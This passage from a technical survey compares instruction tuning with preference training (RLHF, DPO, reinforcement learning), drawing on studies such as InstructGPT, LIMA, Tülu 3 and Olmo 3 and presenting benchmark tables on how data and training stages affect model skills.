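OpenAI combined the results for its three model sizes. The paper reports that InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, instead of 17.2%, but either figure is more than twice the SFT models' rate. Training on demonstrations had therefore already produced the improvement over GPT-3, and preference training seems to have reversed some of it.

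Longer answers are one possible cause. The researchers asked for a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini that gives a quantity for the cheese but none for the beef, the mushrooms or the ketchup. The contractor's demonstration names nine ingredients. InstructGPT's list includes a pound of ground beef, eight ounces of mushrooms and a quarter of a cup of ketchup. InstructGPT invented those amounts, but they make its list look more useful, and a judge might well prefer it. An SFT model that imitates short demonstrations has fewer chances to invent details.

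Short answers can also be unhelpful. TruthfulQA consists of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. An automatic judge rated 51.5% of the largest SFT model's answers as true, but only 27.1% as both true and informative. For InstructGPT, the figures were 71.2% and 68.9%. The researchers warned that this judge overstated the gains from preference training, and human raters found a smaller improvement. Even so, these results suggest that the SFT model often avoided falsehoods by saying very little.

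## What changes when only the instruction data change

Keeping the training method fixed isolates the effect of the data, which OpenAI's experiment could only roughly separate from that of the method. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA separately on each of twelve instruction datasets. They trained every model only to imitate the answers in its dataset, using the same chat format and two passes over the data.

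### One base model, twelve datasets

Some of the datasets consist of rewritten research tasks, some of answers that people wrote for instruction tuning, and some of answers from other language models. Flan V2 is a sample of 100,000 examples from the Flan Collection. ShareGPT consists of chatbot conversations that users shared publicly.

The researchers tested each model on five benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also used AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 open-ended instructions with those of Davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The table shows eight of the twelve datasets.

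| Training data | Source of the answers | Average answer, in tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | – |
| Flan V2 | Research datasets | 31 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 3.2% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | Research datasets | 39 | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.2% |
| Chain of thought | Research datasets with written reasoning | 53 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 6.0% |
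| Dolly | People | 91 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 13.7% |
| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 65 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 21.9% |
| Open Assistant | People | 213 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 58.1% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 162 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 63.1% |
| ShareGPT | Various chatbots | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 70.5% |

The models tuned on Flan V2 and ShareGPT had almost the same MMLU score, but the Flan V2 model won 3.2% of its comparisons and the ShareGPT model won 70.5%. Their averages over all five benchmarks were also close, at 35.1 and 36.3, compared with 33.6 for the base model. The Flan V2 model was better at answering questions about passages in several languages, while the ShareGPT model scored about twice as high on programming.

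The datasets differ in size as well as content, from about 15,000 examples to 210,000. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca allow a cleaner comparison because they contain the same 52,002 prompts with answers from different models. Replacing Davinci-003's answers with GPT-4's nearly tripled the win rate but raised the MMLU score by less than two points. OpenAI's researchers thought FLAN did worse mainly because of its tasks. But the tasks in Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca are identical, so the form and quality of the answers must matter a great deal too.

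### How much of the win rate is length

Flan V2's answers average 31 tokens, about the length of the film club's two-sentence review. That is enough for some requests, but not for a travel itinerary. A model trained to imitate these answers will tend to write short ones.

As a judge, GPT-4 seems to rate short answers lower. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between a model's win rate under GPT-4 and the average number of distinct tokens in its answers. They also built a dummy judge that always chose the answer with more distinct tokens, and its win rates accounted for 91% of the variation in GPT-4's.

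A correlation like this doesn't show that GPT-4 rewards length, since better models may simply give fuller answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested whether it does by changing only the instructions about length. A version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons against its own normal answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Asking for detail helped a weak model much less, raising the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model only from 2.6% to 2.9%.

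Dubois and colleagues then corrected for length by fitting a formula that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. They used it to estimate the win rate if both answers were equally long. This narrowed the GPT-4 model's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, but didn't remove the problem entirely. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), asking for different lengths moved another model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29%.

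People might have judged the twelve models differently, but Wang and colleagues did not ask anyone to compare Flan V2 with ShareGPT. Their 18 raters, all researchers or students, judged how ChatGPT and three models trained on mixtures of the datasets answered 332 instructions. They agreed with GPT-4 that adding model-written answers to a human-written mixture improved the 65-billion-parameter model.

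GPT-4 and the raters seemed to disagree on another comparison. GPT-4 gave a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the full mixture a higher win rate (48.6%) than a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on the human-written part (43.4%). The raters, who also marked whether each answer was acceptable on its own, accepted the larger model's answers more often. GPT-4 may have preferred the smaller model's fuller answers even when they contained more mistakes.

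But long answers are also better training material for reasons beyond judges' preference for them. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained a model on only the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca. People who had been told to ignore length preferred this model to one trained on all 52,000 answers in 71% of 425 comparisons. The researchers suggest that long answers contain more information and are harder to memorise, so the model has to learn the style. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) still describes length as a surprisingly strong baseline for choosing data, in a small-scale test on the data used for Tülu 3.

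### What research tasks and chats each contribute

Wang and colleagues also trained the 13-billion-parameter model on two mixtures. The first combined Flan V2, chain of thought, Dolly and Open Assistant. The second added ShareGPT, GPT4-Alpaca and a set of programming examples, and they named the models trained on it Tülu.

| Training data | GSM8K | Questions in several languages | Programming | AlpacaEval win rate | Average of all six tests |
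|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 | 20.0 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 29.8 |
| ShareGPT | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 | 42.0 |
| Human-written mixture | 38.5 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Full mixture | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 | 45.2 |

The full mixture had the best average, although it came first on only two of the six tests. Its lead over ShareGPT alone came almost entirely from mathematics and questions in several languages, because research data contain more worked solutions and more languages than shared chats do. However, its win rate was 14 points lower than ShareGPT's. With the 65-billion-parameter base model, the full mixture's average was only 0.4 points above ShareGPT's, so mixing may matter less when the base model is strong.

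In *Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) kept the datasets the same size. They took 20,000 examples each from P3 (T0's data), Alpaca and a programming dataset, and trained LLaMA-2 models on every combination. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the one trained only on P3 averaged 58.2 on research benchmarks, and the one trained only on Alpaca averaged 56.9. When GPT-4 rated their answers to open-ended requests out of 100, the P3 model scored 45.8 and the Alpaca model 60.6.

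The ratings for separate qualities help explain this gap. The two models were almost equal on logical correctness, at 47.2 and 47.6. But the P3 model scored 29.0 for completeness and 64.4 for readability, while Alpaca scored 48.0 and 88.0. The P3 model also scored lower for conciseness, which suggests that GPT-4 did not simply give longer answers higher ratings.

Adding P3 to Alpaca left the benchmark average unchanged and lowered the chat rating to 58.2. So research tasks help when they supply something the chats lack, such as step-by-step mathematics, not just because they differ from chats.

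### A thousand chosen examples

If the form of the answers matters so much, a developer might need very few of them. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without preference training. They took 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from Reddit and 50 examples from Super-Natural Instructions. They wrote the other 200 themselves.

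LIMA sought varied prompts but answers in one consistent style, that of a helpful assistant. It selected highly rated answers from Stack Exchange and excluded any written in the first person or shorter than 1,200 characters. Its training answers average about 685 tokens, roughly ten times as long as Alpaca's.

Crowd workers compared answers to 300 prompts and judged LIMA's better or equally good in 65% of comparisons with Davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 won outright 57% of the time. Still, LIMA, fine-tuned on only 1,000 demonstrations, did better than Davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

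This does not show that RLHF was unnecessary, because the two models started from different base models. A fair test would have added preference training to LIMA itself. The researchers also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they acknowledge that the group that wrote these prompts had been in contact with the group that wrote training examples.

LIMA had clear weaknesses as an assistant:

- In 6 out of 10 test conversations, it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. Adding 30 example conversations to the training data cut the failures from 15 in 42 answers to 1 in 46.
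- It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user planned to slip something into a neighbor's dog's food to keep it quiet, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave the tablet sizes. Only 13 of its training examples dealt with such requests.
- An unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could easily produce a weak answer.

LIMA's careful selection of examples may also have mattered less than it seemed. Zhao and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on LIMA's examples and another on Alpaca's 1,000 longest answers. GPT-4 preferred the Alpaca-trained model in 46% of comparisons and the LIMA-trained model in 28%, and the rest were ties. The two models wrote answers of similar length, so GPT-4's bias toward longer answers can't explain the result.

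### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain LIMA's success. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next token of text, and that fine-tuning then teaches it which of the many styles in that text to use with users. The effect of the 30 conversations fits this hypothesis well, since 30 examples can hardly teach a model how conversation works.

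In another test, they trained a smaller model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, and ChatGPT's ratings of its answers did not improve. But those ratings measured how helpful an answer looked. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) instead used tests with correct answers, and found that scores in mathematics, programming and multi-step questions kept rising with more training examples.

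They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%. Because GPT-4o preferred the less accurate model's answers in mathematics, its preferences can't show whether 1,000 examples are enough.

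Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes continued to fall. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can improve a model's reasoning, or at least teach it to apply that reasoning effectively. The second possibility is consistent with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the model already has the ability but rarely uses it.

There is some evidence for the weaker version. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) counts a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is right. By that measure, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 95.4% of GSM8K and the instruction-tuned version 91.5%. Small models did benefit from instruction tuning, which raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama from 29.0% to 67.2% on a harder set of problems. The measure also doesn't show how often a model is right on its first attempt,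 which matters to a user who gets only one answer.

### Measuring the missing information

Part of this dispute is about words, because the hypothesis does not define "knowledge" or "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity. They ask how short a program can be if it has free access to a model and must reach a given score on a task:

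complexity = the length of the shortest program *P* such that the score of *P*, using the model, is at least δ

Here δ is the target score. The length of the shortest program that reaches it shows how much of the information the task requires was missing from the model. The hypothesis is then that, for many difficult tasks, a short program is enough once it can use a pretrained model.

Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the researchers built many programs and measured them. For GSM8K, they proceeded as follows:

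1. They took a pretrained model and counted its weights, along with the standard Python libraries, as free.
2. They wrote programs that adapt the model in one of three ways. A program can put a few worked examples in the prompt, fine-tune the model on some examples before the test, or add a small set of extra parameters.
3. They counted the bits in the Python script and in any examples or parameters it contained. The model itself compresses the examples. A token to which it gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of one half costs one bit and a token with a probability of one eighth costs three.
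4. They ran each program on the test and kept those that no other program beat on both length and score.

Step 3 uses the SFT loss with a different logarithm base, so predictable examples add little to the program.

Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K. A 4,358-bit program raised the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. That is 545 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text, and most of it was the Python script. This is too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to solve most of these problems.

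Solving the remaining problems took far more information. The same model reached 78.4% with a program of at most 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs did not score substantially higher. Whether the adaptation counts as superficial therefore depends on the target score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can accept that scores keep rising with more examples, as Raghavendra and colleagues found, and still call most of the adaptation superficial.

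They also compared smaller models before pretraining, after pretraining, and after post-training, which includes every later stage from instruction tuning to reinforcement learning. With random weights, no program got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best program reached 67.6%, but it needed about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best score required about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference, and the researchers conclude that less than a kilobyte is required. In their account, post-training makes it easy to reach the good performance that pretraining made possible.

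#### Objections to the measure

The programs are short partly because the measure doesn't count the work of finding them, which can involve searching a large dataset for the few examples that work best. After post-training, it also doesn't count the post-training data (about 180 gigabytes for Olmo 3), because whatever the model learned from them is now in its weights, which are excluded from the program's length. The drop to a kilobyte shows that the information is now in the model, but not how much post-training had to add.

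Post-training also raised the best score that any program reached. For SmolLM3 on GSM8K, it rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, a gain that is hard to describe as a change of style. However, the training data for both models included material from GSM8K and from IFEval, the study's test of instructions that software can check, so practice on similar questions could explain part of the improvement. The researchers ran two further tests, on translation and inference, to help separate out this effect.

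Other definitions of "superficial" lead to different conclusions. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) concludes that much of alignment is superficial, but that reasoning and the use of context are not merely so. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, that study counts as superficial only what a model can gain from changes to its last layer. They tried such changes on Olmo 3 7B and got programs that were neither short nor accurate, so they see no reason to define superficiality this way.

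The measure also needs a score that a program can calculate. IFEval can check whether an answer is all in lower case, but not whether the film club would enjoy reading it. The post-trained models had been through every stage, so the results don't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training.

### How much of the gap is a gap between datasets

Data accounted for about half the gap between FLAN and InstructGPT, according to the rough calculation from OpenAI's win rates. Changing only the data can produce a very large gap. Across the twelve datasets, with the same base model and no preference training, the win rate against an RLHF-trained opponent ranged from 3.2% to 70.5%. GPT-4's bias toward long answers inflates that range but probably doesn't account for all of it, because people told to ignore length also preferred a model trained on long answers.

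The highest win rates need careful interpretation because ShareGPT and GPT4-Alpaca contain answers from preference-trained assistants, and a model that imitates those answers gains some of the effects of preference training indirectly. Open Assistant is a better test of instruction tuning alone, since people wrote its answers. A model trained on it still reached a win rate of 58.1%, and LIMA, whose training answers also came from people, did better than Davinci-003 with human judges.

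FLAN's poor results are therefore weak evidence against instruction tuning as a method, since much of the gap came from training on short answers to research tasks. InstructGPT's lead over the SFT baseline is much better evidence for preference training. Neither the twelve-dataset comparison nor LIMA shows how large that remaining advantage is, because neither added preference training to a model already trained on good answers.

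## What preference training adds to an instruction-tuned model's skills

The most direct way to find out what preference training adds is to test the same model before and after it. Anyone can do this with Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (December 2025), because the Allen Institute for AI published copies of each model saved after every stage of training. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 from the institute's own base models. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

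The preferences in these projects come from models, not people. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues collected four models' answers to each prompt and had GPT-4o rate them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen lower-rated answer became the rejected one. The choice of judge made little difference. Models trained on ratings from five different judges averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 on the project's tests. The results show what DPO can do for a model's skills, but they don't show whether human judges would have done better.

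### Which stage moved which score

The table gives scores from Lambert and colleagues and from *Olmo 3*. Each cell shows three scores, taken after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. MATH contains competition problems, and IFEval tests whether models follow instructions in ways that software can check. AlpacaEval scores are length-corrected win rates, here against a version of GPT-4. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, while Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning first. The two projects used different test settings, so only scores in the same row can be safely compared.

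| Model | Knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH) | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 65.9 / 68.7 / 68.2 | 31.5 / 42.0 / 43.7 | 72.8 / 81.1 / 82.4 | 12.4 / 33.5 / 34.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 78.9 / 83.3 / 83.1 | 53.7 / 62.3 / 63.0 | 82.1 / 82.6 / 83.2 | 26.3 / 49.6 / 49.8 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 84.4 / 86.6 / 87.0 | 63.4 / 59.9 / 67.3 | 82.4 / 85.0 / 86.0 | 30.4 / 49.8 / 51.4 |
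| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 67.1 / 69.1 / 69.1 | 65.1 / 79.6 / 87.3 | 81.7 / 82.0 / 85.6 | 21.8 / 43.3 / 40.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 79.0 / 81.9 / 80.9 | 74.4 / 86.6 / 93.4 | 87.7 / 87.3 / 88.8 | 42.2 / 69.7 / 59.8 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 74.9 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 94.4 / 92.4 / 95.1 | 77.9 / 75.9 / 88.2 | 43.9 / 50.6 / 52.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 85.3 / 85.2 / 85.4 | 95.6 / 95.9 / 96.1 | 83.9 / 80.6 / 89.0 | 69.1 / 78.6 / 74.2 |

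DPO's largest effect was on chat, where it raised the win rate by 19 to 28 points for the models that answer directly and by 7 to 10 points for the reasoning models. Reinforcement learning then added at most 1.6 points and lowered the win rate of three of the four Olmo models.

Knowledge changed much less. DPO raised MMLU scores by two to four points for the models that answer directly and left the reasoning models' scores unchanged. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Tülu 3 8B stayed at about 29% throughout. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B rose from 16.5% after SFT to 20.7% after DPO, then fell to 14.1% by the end of training.

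In mathematics, the benefit depended on what the model had already learned from demonstrations. Olmo 3 Think had trained on long worked solutions and scored about 95% on MATH before any preference training, so it had little left to gain. Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B gained 12 points on MATH from DPO and another 7 from reinforcement learning. On the harder AIME 2025, its score rose from 8.2% to 23.3% after DPO and to 57.9% after reinforcement learning. DPO can also lower scores. Tülu 3 405B lost 3.5 points on MATH after DPO, then gained 7.4 in the last stage.

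The reasoning models' ability to follow precise instructions improved most in the reinforcement learning stage, after DPO had slightly reduced it. Reinforcement learning rewarded the models for meeting the kinds of constraints that IFEval tests, so IFEval overstates the improvement. However, the 32-billion-parameter model's score also rose from 34.4% to 47.6% on IFBench, an instruction-following test that the developers held out.

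DPO lowered some of Tülu 3's scores. On safety tests, the 8B model scored 93.1 after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 at the end of training. The 70B model lost three points on DROP, a reading test on which InstructGPT's score had also fallen.

The gains also depend on the training settings. Lambert and colleagues tried several algorithms on an early SFT model that averaged 55.7. Ordinary DPO brought it to 55.2, and RLHF to 55.5 at best. A version of DPO that corrects for answer length scored between 46.8 and 57.3, depending on the settings. Once they had found good settings, DPO took only about 80 GPU-hours for Tülu 3 8B, compared with 192 for SFT and 520 for reinforcement learning.

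### Choosing data for a particular skill

Demonstrations improve a single skill more predictably than comparisons do. Lambert and colleagues removed four kinds of data from the 8B model's SFT mixture, one at a time. Without the mathematics data, GSM8K fell from 76.2% to 64.1%. Without WildChat, a dataset of real user conversations, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 12.4% to 7.5%. Removing the safety data lowered performance on the safety tests by 18 points and barely changed most other scores.

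Adding DPO comparisons of answers to mathematics or programming problems did not improve either skill. *Olmo 3* similarly reports that a larger share of programming prompts unexpectedly made the model worse at programming. But comparisons aimed at precise instructions did help the model follow them.

#### FLAN in current mixtures

Academic instruction data are still used. FLAN supplied 10% of Tülu 3's SFT prompts and 4% of Olmo 3 Instruct's, about 90,000 prompts in each case. Both projects also reused some FLAN prompts for DPO, with new answers from other models. Olmo 3 Think's SFT data did not include FLAN.

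Olmo 3 received far more FLAN data before fine-tuning began. Its developers follow pretraining with "midtraining", a shorter period of next-token prediction on carefully selected text, which included 14.8 million documents from FLAN. Because the base model had already been trained on so many instructions and answers, comparing it with its SFT version would understate how much instruction data contributed.

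*Olmo 3* reports the effect of adding FLAN, which was not among the four kinds of data that Lambert and colleagues removed. The Olmo 3 developers trained the older OLMo 2 on a mixture of 100,000 other examples, with and without FLAN. Adding FLAN raised the average over eight tests from 29.0 to 30.3, mostly through gains on BIG-Bench Hard (29.5 to 35.0) and GSM8K (30.1 to 34.7), but the AlpacaEval win rate stayed at 5.8%. Adding WildChat instead raised the win rate to 19.2%. These results match the pattern among Wang and colleagues' twelve datasets.

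Some of FLAN's benefit may come from training on material similar to the benchmarks, since many benchmarks come from the same research datasets as FLAN. When Olmo 3's developers searched their midtraining data for overlaps, they removed more than 60,000 training examples for DROP alone, from FLAN and other sources. DROP and SQuAD scores then fell substantially. The developers couldn't tell whether the model had lost memorised answers or useful practice at that type of question.

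### Learning from a worse answer

Most of Olmo 3's comparisons had no judge. Its developers used "delta learning", which pairs an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model and assumes that the strong model's answer is better. For the film club's request, a large and a small Qwen model would each write a review, and the large model's would be labeled as better without anyone needing to read either.

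The obvious alternative to preference training is to train the model to imitate only the strong answers. *Olmo 3* compares the two approaches by applying each to the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Model | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Qwen model | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Weak Qwen model | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
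| Olmo after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| The same, after more SFT on the strong answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| The same, after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Imitating the strong answers made Olmo worse on all ten tests, even though a better model wrote them. Training on the same answers paired with bad ones raised the average score by 2.6 points, so the difference must come from the rejected answers and how DPO uses them. This is the best evidence in either project that comparisons can teach a model something that demonstrations don't.

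Better demonstrations might still have helped Olmo. It had already trained on more than two million demonstrations, and its developers suspect that the Qwen answers were weaker than those.

The gap in quality between the preferred and rejected answers seems to matter more than the quality of the preferred answer. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the developers first updated the method they had used for OLMo 2, with a better judge and better models to write the answers. The resulting model averaged 55.4, compared with 55.5 with the old data. They concluded that the pairs contained little contrast because all the new answers were good. They then had weak models write some of the answers and always used the worst answer as the rejected one, which raised the average to 57.4.

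Delta learning alone reached an average score of 57.6, and combining it with the judged pairs reached 60.4. About two-thirds of that 2.8-point gain came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, so the combination may be less broadly useful than it appears from the average.

In the same experiment, delta learning, which used no judge, raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 23.8% to 46.1%, almost as much as the best judged pairs did (47.0%). This makes it less likely that DPO only taught the models to produce responses that GPT models rate highly, a concern because GPT models judged many of the training pairs and a GPT model also judges AlpacaEval.

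Strong models tend to write longer answers, so the preferred answer tended to be longer in both kinds of pair. In a fifth of the pairs, it was longer by more than 500 tokens. For chat prompts, the developers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This filter lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the more concise model was almost always preferred in their informal trials, and it also scored higher after reinforcement learning.

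Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles peaked at about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while AIME scores were still rising at that point.

### Whether DPO is a useful step before reinforcement learning

A developer might skip DPO if reinforcement learning alone can raise mathematics and instruction-following scores. *Olmo 3* tests whether DPO still helps by running 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, once from the SFT checkpoint and once from the DPO checkpoint.

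| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

Combining instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning gave the best average score. On tasks that reinforcement learning targeted directly, including IFEval and the OMEGA mathematics problems, final scores were about the same whether it started from the instruction-tuned model or the DPO model. Where reinforcement learning didn't help, as on AlpacaEval, the DPO model usually kept its lead.

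Reinforcement learning added 1.4 points to these averages after DPO and 1.8 after SFT, although the developers write that it brings greater improvements after DPO. The DPO model finished 2.2 points ahead because it already led before reinforcement learning. That final lead is uncertain because each score comes from one run, and a third of the lead comes from GPQA, which varied more between repeated runs than any other test in the suite.

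DPO may do more than make a model more consistent at problems it could already solve. Olmo's developers gave the SFT and DPO models up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The DPO model did better, which suggests that it could solve some problems that the SFT model could not.

Lambert and colleagues ran a smaller version of this comparison in 2024, using only GSM8K. Both starting models reached the same reward on the training problems, but the SFT model had to change more to get there, and the stronger starting model usually did better on test problems.

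#### Checkable rewards and judged ones

The gains from checkable rewards are not evidence of what people prefer. Tülu 3's final stage used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on about 30,000 prompts from GSM8K, MATH and a set of precise instructions. Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score, but found that the verifiable rewards worked better alone.

In the last training stage of Olmo 3's Think models, about a fifth of the prompts were general chat or exam questions, for which a Qwen model graded each answer between 0 and 1. The stage's gains therefore can't all be attributed to RLVR. The graded prompts seem to have protected the models' chat ability. When the developers trained only on precise instructions, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose, but with the full mix of prompts they could improve IFEval scores without lowering AlpacaEval scores.

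The protection didn't last when the developers continued the 32-billion-parameter Think model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, releasing the result as Olmo 3.1. Scores rose on the checkable tests, from 47.6% to 68.1% on IFBench and from 72.5% to 78.1% on AIME 2025, so those tests alone would not have revealed any loss. But the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 74.2% to 69.1%, the same as after SFT, which erased everything DPO had added to that score.

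### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) found that models fine-tuned on demonstrations did well on the task they had practised but often failed when its rules or appearance changed. Models that were then trained with reinforcement learning coped better. One task was a card game in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a test.

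In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure and looked for its cause, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on demonstrations that always used "up", "down", "left" and "right" for the moves. The model then solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, but none when it was instructed to call the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4.

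The researchers then kept the new prompt but secretly accepted only the old words, and the model succeeded 93% of the time. It could still play the game, but it had stopped using that part of the instructions because that part had never changed in training and so had never mattered.

Lin and colleagues therefore changed the demonstrations in two ways. To make the model read the instructions, they gave the moves random names in each Sokoban example and varied the values of the face cards. To help it with harder problems, they included worked reasoning. The table shows the Qwen model's success rates. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct moves and correct sums. It began after a brief period of SFT on worked reasoning, because the untrained models almost never earned a reward.

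| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Moves called 1 to 4 | Larger grid, two boxes | Cards, as trained | Face cards worth 5 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 23% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 78% | 71% | 1% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 95% | 90% | 26% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 98% | 40% | 96% | 93% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 93% | 80% | 22% |

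Training on varied prompts enabled the model to handle new instructions but not harder puzzles. Training on worked reasoning helped with both, though less reliably when the moves had arbitrary names such as "*" and "&". In that case the model scored 22%, compared with 55% for reinforcement learning. SFT that combined varied prompts with worked reasoning beat reinforcement learning on every test of the Qwen model. Results for a Llama model were similar, except that reinforcement learning did better on the five-card game, scoring 37% to SFT's 23%.

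The study is convincing about why SFT failed in this setting. It is weaker as a contest between the methods:

- The worked reasoning came from another Qwen model that had itself been through reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The researchers kept only its correct answers, so SFT was partly copying what reinforcement learning had discovered.
- Reinforcement learning on Sokoban went badly for the Llama model, which solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles. A better-tuned run might have been a tougher opponent.
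- For every method, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average across the tests, including the altered versions of the games. Someone facing a truly new task couldn't choose that way.

The original failure also has limited relevance to instruction tuning, which by definition uses many different instructions. Ignoring the instruction hurts a model's performance more when it trains on FLAN or P3 than when it sees the same prompt thousands of times.

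Changing the data may not remove every difference, though. Lin and colleagues cite Huan and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning also improved at other kinds of task, while those trained with SFT often got worse at tasks that didn't involve reasoning. That fits Shenfeld and colleagues' earlier finding that SFT causes more forgetting. Lin and colleagues tested only altered versions of the two games their models had practised, so their results don't show whether varied prompts and worked reasoning would prevent such forgetting.

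## How preference training changes values, agreement and variety

Training can change the opinions a model expresses, how readily it agrees with users and how varied its answers are. Tests of mathematics or knowledge don't measure these changes, so researchers have run separate experiments to find out which stage of training causes them.

### Opinions picked up from instruction data

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They took 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, from a collection written by people in 75 countries. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

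At each saved checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities for each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

SFT on WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. This probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. SFT on Alpaca raised the same model's probability of a neutral answer by only 1 percentage point and its probability of a supportive answer by 15.

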